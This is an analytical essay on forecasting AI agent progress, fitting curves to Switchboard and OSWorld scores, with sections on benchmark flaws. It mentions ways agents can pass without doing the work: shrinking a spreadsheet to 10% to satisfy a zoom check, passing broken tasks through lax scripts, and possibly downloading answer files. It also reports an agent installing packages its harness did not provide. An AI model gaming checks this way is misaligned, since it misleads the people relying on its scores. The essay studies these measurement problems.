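Four periods after the last observation, the curve with a floor gives 41 failures per thousand jobs and the pure exponential gives 11. Many deployers would accept 11 failures per thousand but not 41. Switching from the exponential to an S-curve without a floor barely changes the forecast, which is then about 10 per thousand.

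The standard 95% prediction interval around the exponential doesn't help either. For period 7, it runs from 0.5% to 2.8%. If the floor is real, the true figure is 4.1%, well above that range. The interval covers scatter around an exponential and uncertainty about its slope, but not the possibility that the curve isn't an exponential.

The floor on an error rate sometimes comes from the test rather than the technology. In *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, IBM's Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021) reported a 4.3% word error rate on Switchboard, which they described as "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark". In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) rescored the same system's output against reference transcripts that a linguist had corrected, and the error rate fell to 2.3%.

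Most of the corrections fixed errors made by a script that had expanded every contraction in the reference transcripts, turning a spoken "I'm" into "I am". Correcting the transcripts alone lowered the error rate from 4.4% to 2.7%. The rest of the improvement came from changes to the scoring rules, such as ignoring "uh-huh", some of which only made the test more lenient. Even so, about 40% of the errors that remained in 2021 were mistakes in the reference transcripts.

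An agent benchmark's measured error rate also has a floor if some of its scoring scripts reject correct work. That floor doesn't apply in production, where those scripts aren't used. But real work can have a different floor if some jobs can't be completed correctly, such as expense claims with unreadable receipts. A benchmark with only solvable, correctly scored tasks won't reveal it.

### Two forecasts of Switchboard's error rate

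Speech recognition has a long enough record to test these formulas. Suppose a forecaster in 2004 had fitted them to the three error rates that Saon and colleagues use to mark the progress of those years: 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000 and 15.2% in 2004. In the fitted pure exponential, the error rate halves every 5.9 years. In the S-curve, the odds of success double every 4.3 years. The exponential with a floor levels off at 13.7%. It passes exactly through all three points, but this is not evidence in its favor, because a formula with three adjustable numbers can be expected to fit three points.

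| Year | Actual result | Exponential | S-curve | Exponential with floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 16.1% | 6.2% | 4.8% | 14% |
| 2015 | 8.0% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 14% |
| 2016 | 5.8% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 14% |
| 2021 | 4.3% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 14% |

Both kinds of curve were fitted to the same three points, and both led to mistaken forecasts. The curves without a floor spread the rapid gains of the 1990s over the whole period and carried them forward, so they were far too optimistic throughout. The curve with a floor did well for about ten years, since typical systems still had error rates of 12–14% in early 2015. But by October 2016 the actual error rate was less than half of the curve's supposed minimum.

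Adding rougher figures from the 1990s makes the exponential's projection for 2015 slightly less accurate. *Learning string edit distance* puts the error rate in the summer of 1996 above 45%, and the speech research site ISIP lists a best score of 35.1% in the autumn 1997 tests, on a different set of recordings. With these included, the halving time shortens to 5.3 years and the projection for 2015 becomes 3.3%.

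Now suppose another forecaster fits a curve to results from 2011, the year of the first large gains from deep neural networks, to October 2016. *Deep Speech* (2014) lists an error rate of 16.1% for the 2011 system. IBM had reached 10.4% by 2014, 8.0% in May 2015 and 6.6% in April 2016. *The IBM 2016 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2016) reports the last of these figures. Microsoft reached 6.2% and then 5.8% in autumn 2016. The table compares the projections with later results and includes a projection with a floor fixed at 4%.

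| Date | Actual result | Exponential | S-curve | Exponential with 4% floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| 2021 | 4.3% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 4.4% |

The pure exponential, in which the error rate halves every 3.6 years, was almost exactly right ten months ahead. Nearly five years ahead, the actual error rate was 1.8 percentage points, or about 70%, higher than forecast.

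The 4% floor has to come from outside the curve, because the six points showed no sign of one. Errors had been falling faster towards the end, so fitting the floor to the data would have given zero. In 2016 a forecaster could have taken the 4% from the human error rate that researchers then cited, or from how often careful transcribers disagreed with each other. Using it made the 2017 forecast worse and the 2021 forecast much better. Some of the 2021 forecast's accuracy was luck, because Faria and colleagues' corrections account for only about 2 of the 4 points, and there is no evidence that the other 2 were permanent.

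The corrected score of 2.3% is not fair evidence that the exponential was right to give 2.5% for 2021, because the 2011–2016 results used the old answer key and would have come down as well. Amazon's commercial service, for instance, went from 8.3% to 5.0% when Faria and colleagues rescored it.

### Breaks in method

The 2004 forecast failed because engineers later replaced the method that had produced its data. A curve fitted to one method's results measures how fast people are improving that method, not when a replacement will arrive or how good it will be. The 2016 forecaster did better over the short term by starting the curve at the 2011 break, but this required knowing that 2011 was a break. In 2012, with only one or two results from the new networks, a forecaster would have had to rely on judgement to decide that.

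Fitting a single curve across the break doesn't solve the problem. An exponential fitted to all nine results from 1995 to 2016 has a halving time of 8.9 years and predicts an error rate of about 6.6% for 2017, higher than Microsoft had already achieved. Its prediction of 4.8% for 2021 is fairly close, but only because slow progress in the 2000s happened to offset the faster progress before and after.

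A smooth curve can also conceal breaks in the trend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) models progress as the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve. The product can look like steady exponential growth while new technologies keep arriving, but it levels off after the last one matures. On this view, extending an exponential over many years assumes that engineers will keep finding new methods at the same rate. That may be a reasonable assumption in an active field, but a close fit to past data is not evidence for it.

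### Other faults of extrapolation

Ge and colleagues also show how much a forecast can depend on choosing the formula after seeing the data. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the length of software task that an AI model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR fits an exponential to its series of estimates. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the same series and found that its steepest point, after which growth slows, had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

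Ge and colleagues had only 15 models, and they acknowledge that they judged the curves on the same points they had used for fitting. They also fitted the S-curve by minimising errors in the length itself, so the newest models dominated, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the length, which gives old and new models similar weight. A more detailed version of the S-curve model gave nearly the same projections as METR's exponential until about July 2026, so data from before then could hardly have shown which curve was right. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), whose data run to May 2026, still describes the growth as exponential.

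The six Switchboard results from 2011 to 2016 are a more extreme example. A straight line that drops 1.9 points a year fits them more closely than the exponential does, but it reaches zero errors in autumn 2019 and goes negative after that. Its forecast for August 2017 was 4.2%, so a single later result was enough to show that the line was wrong.

Points on these curves are usually record scores, which rise as more teams enter even if nobody's system gets better. If 20 teams enter a benchmark of 369 tasks, and every agent has an 80% chance of completing each task, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The highest of the 20 scores will average nearly 84%. With 100 teams, the highest will average about 85%.

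Tuning a system on the test has a similar effect. Tüske and colleagues chose some of their system's settings by trying them on the Switchboard test. To check that this hadn't misled them, they then ran the system on five other sets of phone calls, where its error rate ranged from 4.6% to 9.0%. Their record of 4.3% on Switchboard was the lowest of the six rates.

Tests also change while their names stay the same. The 15.2% error rate from 2004 comes from a series of evaluations that began in April 2002, according to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, and isn't strictly comparable with the 19.3% from 2000. The figures of 43% for 1995 and above 45% for 1996 probably describe different systems tested on different recordings, and reading them as one series would suggest that speech recognition got worse.

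Published intervals rarely cover the possibility that the fitted formula is wrong. *Decoding the decoder* (2026), on software that reads attempted speech from electrodes in the brain, fits a power law to results from five amounts of training data, up to 8,800 examples, and extends the curve to 100,000. The formula has no floor, meaning no level of error that remains however much data is added. The 95% bands around the projection come from repeatedly resampling the results and refitting the same formula, so they leave out the possibility of a floor. The researchers warn that a power law requires the data to stay much the same as more are collected, while signals from implanted electrodes drift.

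### An honest fit

A forecaster can't remove these faults but can stop them from staying hidden. A reasonable procedure has seven steps.

1. Build the series from one version of one test, with the same scoring rules and number of attempts throughout. If the test changed, rerun an old system on the new version to measure the difference, or start a new series.
2. Write down the candidate formulas before looking at the fits. They should include at least one with a floor and one without.
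3. Estimate the floor by examining failures. A person who reads through fifty failed attempts and finds that ten were correct has learned more about the test's floor than a curve through six points could show.
4. Hold back the latest results, fit each formula to the rest and compare the forecasts with what was held back. Do this from several cut-off dates, and include the forecast that nothing will change, since a formula that can't beat it is useless.
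5. Look at the misses in order of date. In the floor example, the exponential was too low at both ends and too high in the middle, and this kind of bow is a sign that the formula is wrong even when every miss is small.
6. Refit the surviving formulas to all the data and report the full range of their forecasts. If one gives 1% and another gives 4%, the honest forecast is "1% to 4%", widened for scatter.
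7. Extend the curve no further than the held-back test has covered, and name the developments that would make it obsolete, such as a new training method.

Nguyen and Fithian compared rival formulas by repeatedly fitting them to four-fifths of METR's data and scoring them on the remaining fifth. METR's original method draws a separate S-curve for each AI model, relating its success rate to the length of the task. A simpler version, which gives all the curves the same steepness, did better on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. This test checks how well a formula predicts missing results for existing tasks and models, but a forecaster also needs to leave the newest models out of the fit and test the formula on them.

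Testing a curve against held-back results works less well when there are few results. In the floor example, an exponential fitted to the first three periods gives 5.0% for the fourth, when the actual error rate was 6%. On a benchmark of 369 tasks, chance can move a 6% error rate by more than a point in either direction, so one held-back result couldn't have shown which curve was right.

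## How fast have agents' completion rates on software tasks risen since 2024?

OSWorld, a set of 369 short desktop tasks from Xie and colleagues, is the most useful benchmark for trying out these formulas because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba all have scores on it. The highest completion rate rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 86.0% in August 2026. Testers changed the tasks, the step limit and the software around the models during that time, so not all of the rise comes from better models. Extending the trend to 99% gives a date in 2028 or around 2030, depending on the formula.

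### The test

Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building the tasks, many of them based on forum questions, tutorials and how-to videos. The agent works in a virtual machine running Ubuntu Linux, with programs such as the Chrome browser, the LibreOffice office suite and the image editor GIMP. About a quarter of the tasks involve more than one program. Thirty are impossible, usually because the user asks for a feature that doesn't exist, and the agent passes by declaring them infeasible. Eight others need a Google Drive account that is awkward to set up, so Xie and colleagues allow testers to skip them and run the remaining 361.

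Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the benchmark, cites an analysis in which the median task takes six actions (clicks, text entries or key presses). One six-action task is to fill the background layer of an open image with green. Only 5% of tasks need more than 50 actions, but grading a pile of multiple-choice exams and entering the marks in a spreadsheet takes 104.

To get a human completion rate, Xie and colleagues tested students who had basic computer skills but hadn't seen the tasks or the software before. The students completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds per task. Under the same conditions, they completed 88% of a sample from WebArena, an older benchmark of web tasks, with a median time of 35 seconds. Since the 72.36% comes from people new to the software, someone who uses LibreOffice every day would presumably do better.

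The models of 2024 did far worse. GPT-4 achieved the 12.24% by reading a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen, without seeing the screen itself. The best model that worked from screenshots alone, as most leading models now do, completed 5.80%. These models often clicked in the wrong place or repeated an action that had already failed. GPT-4 completed 3% of the tasks involving several programs, while people did about as well on those as on the other tasks.

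### The 2025 revision

By mid-2025 many OSWorld tasks had stopped working properly. Some websites had changed their layout, and others had started to block automated visitors. Scoring scripts also rejected valid answers. For instance, the instructions for joining two data files didn't specify how to handle the header rows, so several results were reasonable. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how about ten people spent two months working through more than 300 such problems, many of them reported by AI companies. The lab released the repaired benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, on 28 July 2025. It also moved the test to Amazon's cloud, where 50 virtual machines can run at once, and started publishing official results. To produce these results, it runs the agents itself or, for institutions it trusts, examines their logs.

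XLANG Lab and Epoch AI differ on how much the update changed. XLANG Lab writes that it mostly altered the scoring scripts and edited instructions only when it had to. Epoch AI found that the update changed most of the instructions, and that the lab has since changed another 10% or so. It warns that such repairs can look like progress, since a model's score rises when a broken task is fixed.

The revision made little difference to at least one model's score. With a limit of 50 steps, OpenAI's Operator scored 32.6% on the original version, and the model behind it scored 31.3% on the revised version. This suggests that the repairs weren't the main cause of the steep rise after mid-2025, though one comparison isn't conclusive, and OpenAI may have updated the model between the two tests.

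Reports often omit which version of OSWorld they used. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced every "OSWorld" with "OSWorld-Verified" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a technical report on the model.

### The leading scores

The table lists single models that set or came close to a record. The official results come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of XLANG Lab's results table. Most of the others come from Steel.dev's OSWorld leaderboard, which collects published scores. The figure for late 2024 comes from LLM Stats' *OSWorld Screenshot-only*.

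| Date | Model | Completion rate | Version | Step limit | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4, text list only | 12.24% | Original | 15 | Xie and colleagues |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.9% | Original | Not stated | Anthropic |
| January 2025 | OpenAI Operator | 32.6% | Original | 50 | Quoted by Simular, a rival developer |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | Verified | 100 | Official, July 2025 |
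| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% | Verified | 100 | Official, July 2025 |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | Verified | 100 | Official, October 2025 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.3% | Verified | Not stated | Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.7% | Verified | Not stated | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | Verified | Not stated | OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Holo3, a specialised model | 80.4% | Verified | 100 | Official, two runs |
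| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | Verified | 100 | Anthropic, revised harness, five runs |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | Verified | 100 | Official, one run |

Differences of a point or two in this table mean little. Holo3's two official runs had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and Anthropic's own five-run average for Fable 5 is 85.0%, a point below the official result.

The highest score for a single model as of October 2026 is 86.1%, which Alibaba reported for its Qwen3.8-Max. That is level with Fable 5, but it doesn't show that progress has stopped, because Steel.dev lists the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra only under *OSWorld 2.0*, the harder successor. Scores on *OSWorld 2.0* and other variants don't belong in the same series. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026), for example, split more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and used language models to judge whether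 agents met them. Claude Opus 5 got 75.7% by that measure and 83.4% by the usual one.

A start-up called TheAGI Company claimed 76.26% for its OSAgent in October 2025, and Opus 4.6 narrowly passed the students' completion rate in February. Although both results came before GPT-5.4's 75.0%, Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop*, an Italian trade-press article, described that score as the first time a machine had handled everyday computer tasks more reliably than an expert operator. The students weren't experts, and Xie and colleagues measured their rate before the 2025 repairs, which would probably have raised it too.

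Opus 4.8 scored 84% on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, according to a tester at the browser company Browserbase quoted by Vellum. Its score on desktop tasks was almost the same in mid-2026, but these results don't show whether performance on the two kinds of task had improved at the same pace.

### More steps and better harnesses

The step limit rose from 15 to 100 while the scores were rising. In XLANG Lab's results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of tasks with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. The table shows a rise of 51 points between GPT-4 in April 2024 and Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, but the rise would be about 20 points smaller if Sonnet 4.5 had the same step limit as GPT-4.

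Those 20 points reflect more capable agents as well as a change in the rules, since weak agents gain almost nothing from extra steps. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 4.4% with 15 steps and 5.0% with 100, presumably because it kept making the same mistakes. Earlier models mostly couldn't use a long run to notice an error and recover from it.

The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, has also improved. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic fixed a bug in the tool that lets the model zoom in on part of the screen and raised the output limit from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens per turn. The company then reran its older models and concluded that it had been underreporting their scores. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 78.0% to 82.8% on the new harness, 0.6 points below Opus 4.8's 83.4%. LLM Stats still compares Opus 4.8 with the old score, which makes the gain between the two models look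 like 5.4 points.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. In June 2026, The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* reported scores of 83.4 for Opus 4.8, 78.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 78.4 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Opus 4.8's lead is about as large as the improvement Opus 4.7 got from a new test harness, so it may reflect differences in the harness as much as differences between the models.

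### Systems built from several parts

Some entries combine one or more models with additional software. For example, one model may plan while another finds where to click. XLANG Lab calls these entries agentic frameworks and marks them separately. All of those below could write and run code as well as use the mouse and keyboard.

| Date | System | Models inside | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
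| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | Not listed | 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Agent S3, ten attempts | GPT-5 | 69.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3, ten attempts | Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | 72.6% |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent | Opus 4.5 | 74.5% |
| April 2026 | OpenAPA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% |
| May 2026 | Pointer Agent | Opus 4.7 | 83.6% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Not listed | 90.2% |

Agent S3's scores come from making ten attempts at each task and choosing one. With a single attempt it scored 62.6% in October and 66.0% in December, so the extra attempts added about seven points. An employer can't easily get this gain on a live system.

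These systems once had a large lead over single models, but it has shrunk. CoACT-1 led the best officially tested model by 17 points in August 2025, while a year later the Intelligence-Indeed Agent led by only four. Good software around a weaker model can still raise its score substantially. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in its official run, 78.5% on Anthropic's revised harness and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent. The total difference of 9.4 points is about what the whole field gains in four months.

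### Extending the series to 99%

The simplest way to extend the series is to draw each curve through two points, GPT-4's 12.24% from April 2024 and Opus 4.8's 83.4% from 26 months later.

For the S-curve, the odds of success rose 36-fold, from 0.14 to 5.0, doubling about every 5 months. A 99% completion rate means odds of 99, which would take another 4.3 doublings, so the curve reaches it in April 2028.

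Errors fell from 87.8% to 16.6%, halving about every 11 months. If this exponential decline continues, the error rate will reach 1% after another four halvings, in February 2030.

The same two scores thus give dates 22 months apart, and the gap widens at higher completion rates. For 99.9%, the S-curve gives August 2029 and the exponential February 2033. The starting point matters much less. Starting the series with the best screenshot-only score of 5.80%, which is arguably fairer, makes the S-curve's date for 99% four months earlier and the exponential's two months earlier.

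The curves diverge because errors keep halving every 11 months on the exponential, while on the S-curve the halving time shrinks to about 5 months. From Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Fable 5 in August 2026, errors halved about every 7 months. This looks more like the S-curve, but the switch to better harnesses may have exaggerated the speedup.

### Holding back 2026

It would be fairer to compare the curves by fitting both to the seven scores from 2024 and 2025, then using them to predict the five from 2026. In these fits, the odds double every 4.6 months and the error rate halves every 12.7 months.

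| Date | Actual score | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 72.7% | 75.7% | 68.6% |
| March 2026 | 75.0% | 78.4% | 70.3% |
| April 2026 | 80.4% | 80.9% | 71.8% |
| June 2026 | 83.4% | 85.1% | 74.8% |
| August 2026 | 86.0% | 88.6% | 77.4% |

The S-curve slightly overestimated progress every time, by an average of about 2 points. The exponential underestimated it by about 7 points on average and by nearly 9 from April onwards. Both were more accurate than the forecast of no change, which missed by 13 points.

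The forecaster could have anticipated some of this at the end of 2025. The exponential fitted the old scores badly, putting the completion rate for April 2024 at minus 4%. Agents had improved slowly in 2024 and quickly in 2025, a pattern that the S-curve can follow but the exponential can't.

The S-curve's advantage over the exponential is less certain than the table suggests, because Anthropic introduced a new harness after the scores used for fitting and before the June score. The new harness raised Opus 4.7's score by 4.8 points. If it did the same for Opus 4.8, that model would have scored about 78.6% on the old harness, and the exponential's June forecast would have been closer than the S-curve's. A forecaster could equally keep the Opus 4.8 score and raise the earlier Claude scores. The problem is that the series mixes two harnesses, which forecasters can't completely avoid with the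 published figures.

The official runs of Claude models with a 100-step limit are the closest thing to a uniform series, although XLANG Lab has kept editing the instructions. The last row of the next table uses only the first and last of those runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 35.6% and Fable 5's 86.0%.

| Scores used | 99% if the odds keep doubling | 99% if the error rate keeps halving |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Opus 4.8 | April 2028 | February 2030 |
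| Seven scores from 2024 and 2025 | January 2028 | May 2031 |
| All twelve scores | March 2028 | November 2029 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5 | April 2028 | February 2029 |

The S-curve's dates all fall within about three months of one another, while the exponential's spread over more than two years. This favors the S-curve as a description of the past two years, but it only weakly supports a forecast of 99% in spring 2028. No single model in the series has scored above about 86%, and curves that agree at that level can still diverge above it. Neither formula includes a minimum error rate to account for the benchmark's broken tasks.

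## How much of that rise is better operation of software?

The leading models do well on new tasks as well as on OSWorld, which would be hard to explain if they had barely improved at operating software. But four other factors probably each explain part of the rise in OSWorld scores. XLANG Lab repaired the test during that period, agents can use a script as a shortcut on many tasks, models may have memorised the right clicks, and newer harnesses give the models more help.

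### Broken tasks and the ceiling

Epoch AI's two reviewers judged that about 10% of OSWorld tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid, a rate they consider normal for an AI benchmark. One reviewer went through every task, and the other checked a random sample. One task asks for the "medium price" in a table. The answer key gives 24.93, but the reviewers got 25.27. Another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that they couldn't identify.

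About 10% of tasks also depend on live websites. In one, the agent must find the cheapest New York hotel on TripAdvisor. The scoring script looks for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign would make the task impossible to pass. XLANG Lab found that another task relied on an export feature that Speedtest.net had since removed.

Scoring errors can lower or raise a score. A car-hire task asks for dates "from the 10th to the 11th", but its script also requires a time of noon, which the instruction never mentions. In a spreadsheet task, the user complains that the cells are too big. The script checks only that the zoom level went down, so an agent can pass by shrinking the sheet to an unreadable 10%. *GoldiBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional editing, describes OSWorld's "increase/decrease" checks in general as testing only the direction of a change.

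*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 OSWorld-Verified runs that the scripts had marked as failures. In eight of them, the agent had done the task correctly in a way the script didn't recognise. In two more, the task was impossible because it concerned the battery percentage and the virtual machine had no battery. So 10 of the 57 verdicts were wrong, or 18%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 29%. The share of marked failures that are wrong is probably higher for today's best models, which have fewer genuine failures but face the same broken tasks. The study didn't audit any passes, so it doesn't show how much lax scripts inflate scores.

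If no agent could pass an invalid task, the highest possible score would be about 90%. The Intelligence-Indeed Agent scored 90.2%, slightly above that. Either agents pass some invalid tasks, through lax scripts or lucky guesses, or XLANG Lab has repaired some since the review. The highest possible score is therefore between 90.2% and 100%.

A ceiling has little effect on the curve now but a large effect later. The table shows the S-curve that passes through GPT-4's 12.24% and Claude Opus 4.8's 83.4%, extended under three ceilings. For a ceiling L, the odds p / (1 − p) become p / (L − p).

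| Ceiling | August 2026 | August 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 86.9% | 97.2% |
| 95% | 86.1% | 93.4% |
| 92% | 85.6% | 91.0% |

Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% in August 2026, which is within a point of all three curves. A year later the curves differ by six points. The S-curve reaches 99% in spring 2028, but the two lower curves never do, so that date may have no meaning on this version of the test. A plateau at 92% wouldn't necessarily show that agents had stopped improving, since they might be passing every task that can be passed.

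Epoch AI considers XLANG Lab's continual editing highly unusual for a fixed benchmark. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, argues for auditing and repairing tests after release. Giving each repaired version its own number would partly address both concerns. Starting over with a new benchmark doesn't avoid faulty tests. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in 27 of 82 tasks from a newer benchmark, *Agents' Last Exam*, the scoring program accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one.

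Repairs to the benchmark explain only a small part of the recent rise. XLANG Lab measured Claude Sonnet 4 at 41.4% in July 2025 on the version it had just repaired, and Fable 5 scored about 45 points more 13 months later. Epoch AI found that about 10% of the instructions changed after the July release. Even if every change had turned a failure into a pass, the changes would account for only about 10 of the 45 points. However, Epoch AI made its count when the record was still below 70%, so it doesn't cover later edits.

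Some of the rise probably also comes from better guesses about what the user wants, which is a useful skill in an assistant but a different one from operating software. Epoch AI's reviewers were surprised by how often working out the user's intent was the hardest part of a task. One task was to align "the first textbox" on several slides, but the instruction didn't specify whether to move the box or the text inside it. One reviewer thought this made the task hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended meaning.

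### Scripts instead of clicks

Epoch AI found that an agent can complete about 15% of OSWorld tasks, such as forcing a frozen word processor to quit, using only a terminal. In another 30% or so, the agent can replace much of the intended clicking with commands and short Python programs. For example, to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, a person would probably select and drag, but an agent can use a few lines of code.

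Agents do take these shortcuts. Epoch AI watched Claude Sonnet 4 install two Python spreadsheet packages to collect contact details from a set of documents, even though its harness had no tool for running code. OSWorld's scripts check only the final state, so a correct result earns full marks whether or not the agent took a shortcut.

For an employer, scripting is mostly a sensible way to work. A script fills five hundred cells as easily as five, without misclicking. Many people would work this way too if they knew how to program. But scripting becomes a problem when someone uses the score to predict how an agent will do where scripts aren't available, such as in a web-based expense system or on an office computer whose security settings block the terminal. A script can also overwrite formatting or notes the user wanted to keep, and a checker that reads only the cell values wouldn't detect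 this.

Scripts can't account for most of the rise. About 55% of OSWorld tasks offer no large shortcut, so an agent has to use the screen. Even if all of GPT-4's 12.24% score came from these tasks, it completed at most 22% of them. Fable 5 scored 86%. Even if it passed all of the 45% of tasks that do have a shortcut, the other 41 points came from tasks that need the screen, so it completed at least about 75% of those. Fable 5 was allowed 100 steps and GPT-4 only 15, so not all of the increase comes from the model. The calculation also assumes that Epoch AI sorted the tasks correctly and that OSWorld's scoring is accurate.

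### Replaying recorded clicks

An OSWorld task starts in the same state every time, with the same files and window positions. An agent that knew the right clicks in advance could therefore pass without looking at the screen. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026). They recorded the actions from successful runs by Claude Opus 4.6 and wrote a program of about one megabyte that repeated them blindly. They did the same on MobileWorld, a phone benchmark, with recordings from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and on DigiWorld, their own phone benchmark, again with Opus 4.6.

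| | OSWorld | MobileWorld | DigiWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.6% | 32.7% | 45.7% |
| Blind replay | 71.1% | 41.5% | 6.9% |

The replay program can beat the model it copies because it needs only one success per task. Suppose the model has a chance p of completing a task, and the researchers record k independent attempts. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case there is a successful recording, and on a computer that always starts in the same state and responds in the same way, playing it back succeeds again. The replay program's chance of success on that task is therefore

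1 − (1 − p)^k

which is exactly the model's pass@k. Averaging over all tasks gives the same equality for the whole benchmark. With a 50% chance per attempt and three recorded attempts, the replay program succeeds 87.5% of the time. If the model can complete every task occasionally, enough recordings bring the replay score as close to 100% as anyone likes.

Real benchmarks come close to this but don't match it, because websites change and programs sometimes load slowly. The script's half-point lead on OSWorld is about two tasks, which is weak evidence that it "outperforms" the model there. The MobileWorld result is stronger evidence, although the team used only 96 of that benchmark's 201 tasks.

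D'Oro and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent knows the correct sequence of actions, rather than whether it can reason about what it sees. Their experiment shows only that an OSWorld score can't distinguish an agent that reads the screen from one that remembers the answers. It isn't evidence that any model remembers them, because the replay program got its actions from Opus 4.6, which had found them while looking at the screen.

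Xie and colleagues publish recordings of all officially verified runs on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, and these could end up in a model's training data. The correct output files are also online, so an agent could in principle download one during the test. Epoch AI rates the contamination risk as medium and knows of no case of an agent downloading the answers.

DigiWorld makes memorisation much less useful by varying the starting state. Its 15 Android apps, which the Meta team built for the purpose, include a bank, a music player and a parking service. A task template such as "send an amount to a recipient" can appear with different amounts, recipients, account histories, colours, layouts and opening screens. An automatic check removes combinations that are impossible or already complete at the start, leaving more than 3.2 million. Blind replay worked almost only for simple navigation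 such as logging out, where the button stays in the same place.

Opus 4.6 scored 25 points lower on DigiWorld than on OSWorld, but this drop doesn't measure how much it had memorised, because the benchmarks differ in other ways. DigiWorld has different apps on a different kind of device, and the agent can only tap, type and scroll, with no terminal. The 39-point gap between Opus 4.6 and the replay program is more informative because it shows how much the model gains from responding to what is on the screen.

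The model is also sensitive to an app's appearance, which shouldn't matter. When the researchers changed only an app's colours, fonts and layout, Opus 4.6's success rate moved up or down by an average of 16 percentage points. Some of that must be chance, since each rate comes from a limited number of attempts. OSWorld can't reveal this kind of sensitivity because its starting states are fixed.

### Intervals that are too narrow

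D'Oro and colleagues also found that common ways of calculating uncertainty make agents' scores look far more precise than they are. If a 95% confidence interval works properly, it contains the true value in 95% of cases. The researchers tested several kinds in simulations based on DigiWorld results:

| Variation that the interval accounts for | How often it contained the true score |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts only | 17% |
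| Attempts and starting conditions | 56% |
| Attempts, starting conditions and choice of tasks | 95% |

Repeating the same tasks many times measures performance on those tasks precisely but gives little information about other tasks or starting conditions. In a simulation where tasks differed less from one another, the narrowest interval contained the true score more often, but still only 60% of the time.

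Single tasks have a similar problem. With three attempts per task, the textbook interval for a success rate contained the true rate only 25% of the time. When all three attempts succeed, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which implies no uncertainty. An alternative that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 contains the true rate close to 95% of the time, even with so few attempts.

The simplest calculation treats OSWorld's 361 tasks as independent draws from a large pool of similar ones. It gives Fable 5's 86.0% a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way, a range that includes Opus 4.8's 83.4%. The true uncertainty is larger, because tasks in the same program tend to succeed or fail together, but it is not plausibly large enough to explain the rise from 12% to 86%.

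### The software around the model

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a harness can add by testing the same models in three setups on 676 macOS tasks. In the first, the model had only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. The second was Agent S3, which divides the work among several agents. The third was OpenClaw, which can run commands and control Mac programs directly, and which comes with a library of stored procedures, called skills, for common jobs. The table shows completion rates for Claude Opus 4.6. The last two columns exclude tasks where it was unclear whether a stored procedure applied.

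| Setup | All tasks | Stored procedure exists | No stored procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen, mouse and keyboard | 39.2% | 55.9% | 16.2% |
| Agent S3 | 66.9% | 84.3% | 48.8% |
| OpenClaw | 73.7% | 89.4% | 45.6% |

Fu and colleagues attribute OpenClaw's advantage mainly to its stored procedures. For Opus 4.6, those procedures explain OpenClaw's lead over Agent S3, since the lead disappears on tasks that no stored procedure covers. They don't explain its lead over screen control, which was 33.5 points on tasks with a stored procedure and 29.4 points on tasks without one. Agent S3 achieved most of the same gain over screen control without any stored procedures. Both harnesses let the model use routes other than the mouse and keyboard, so much of the gain may come from running code.

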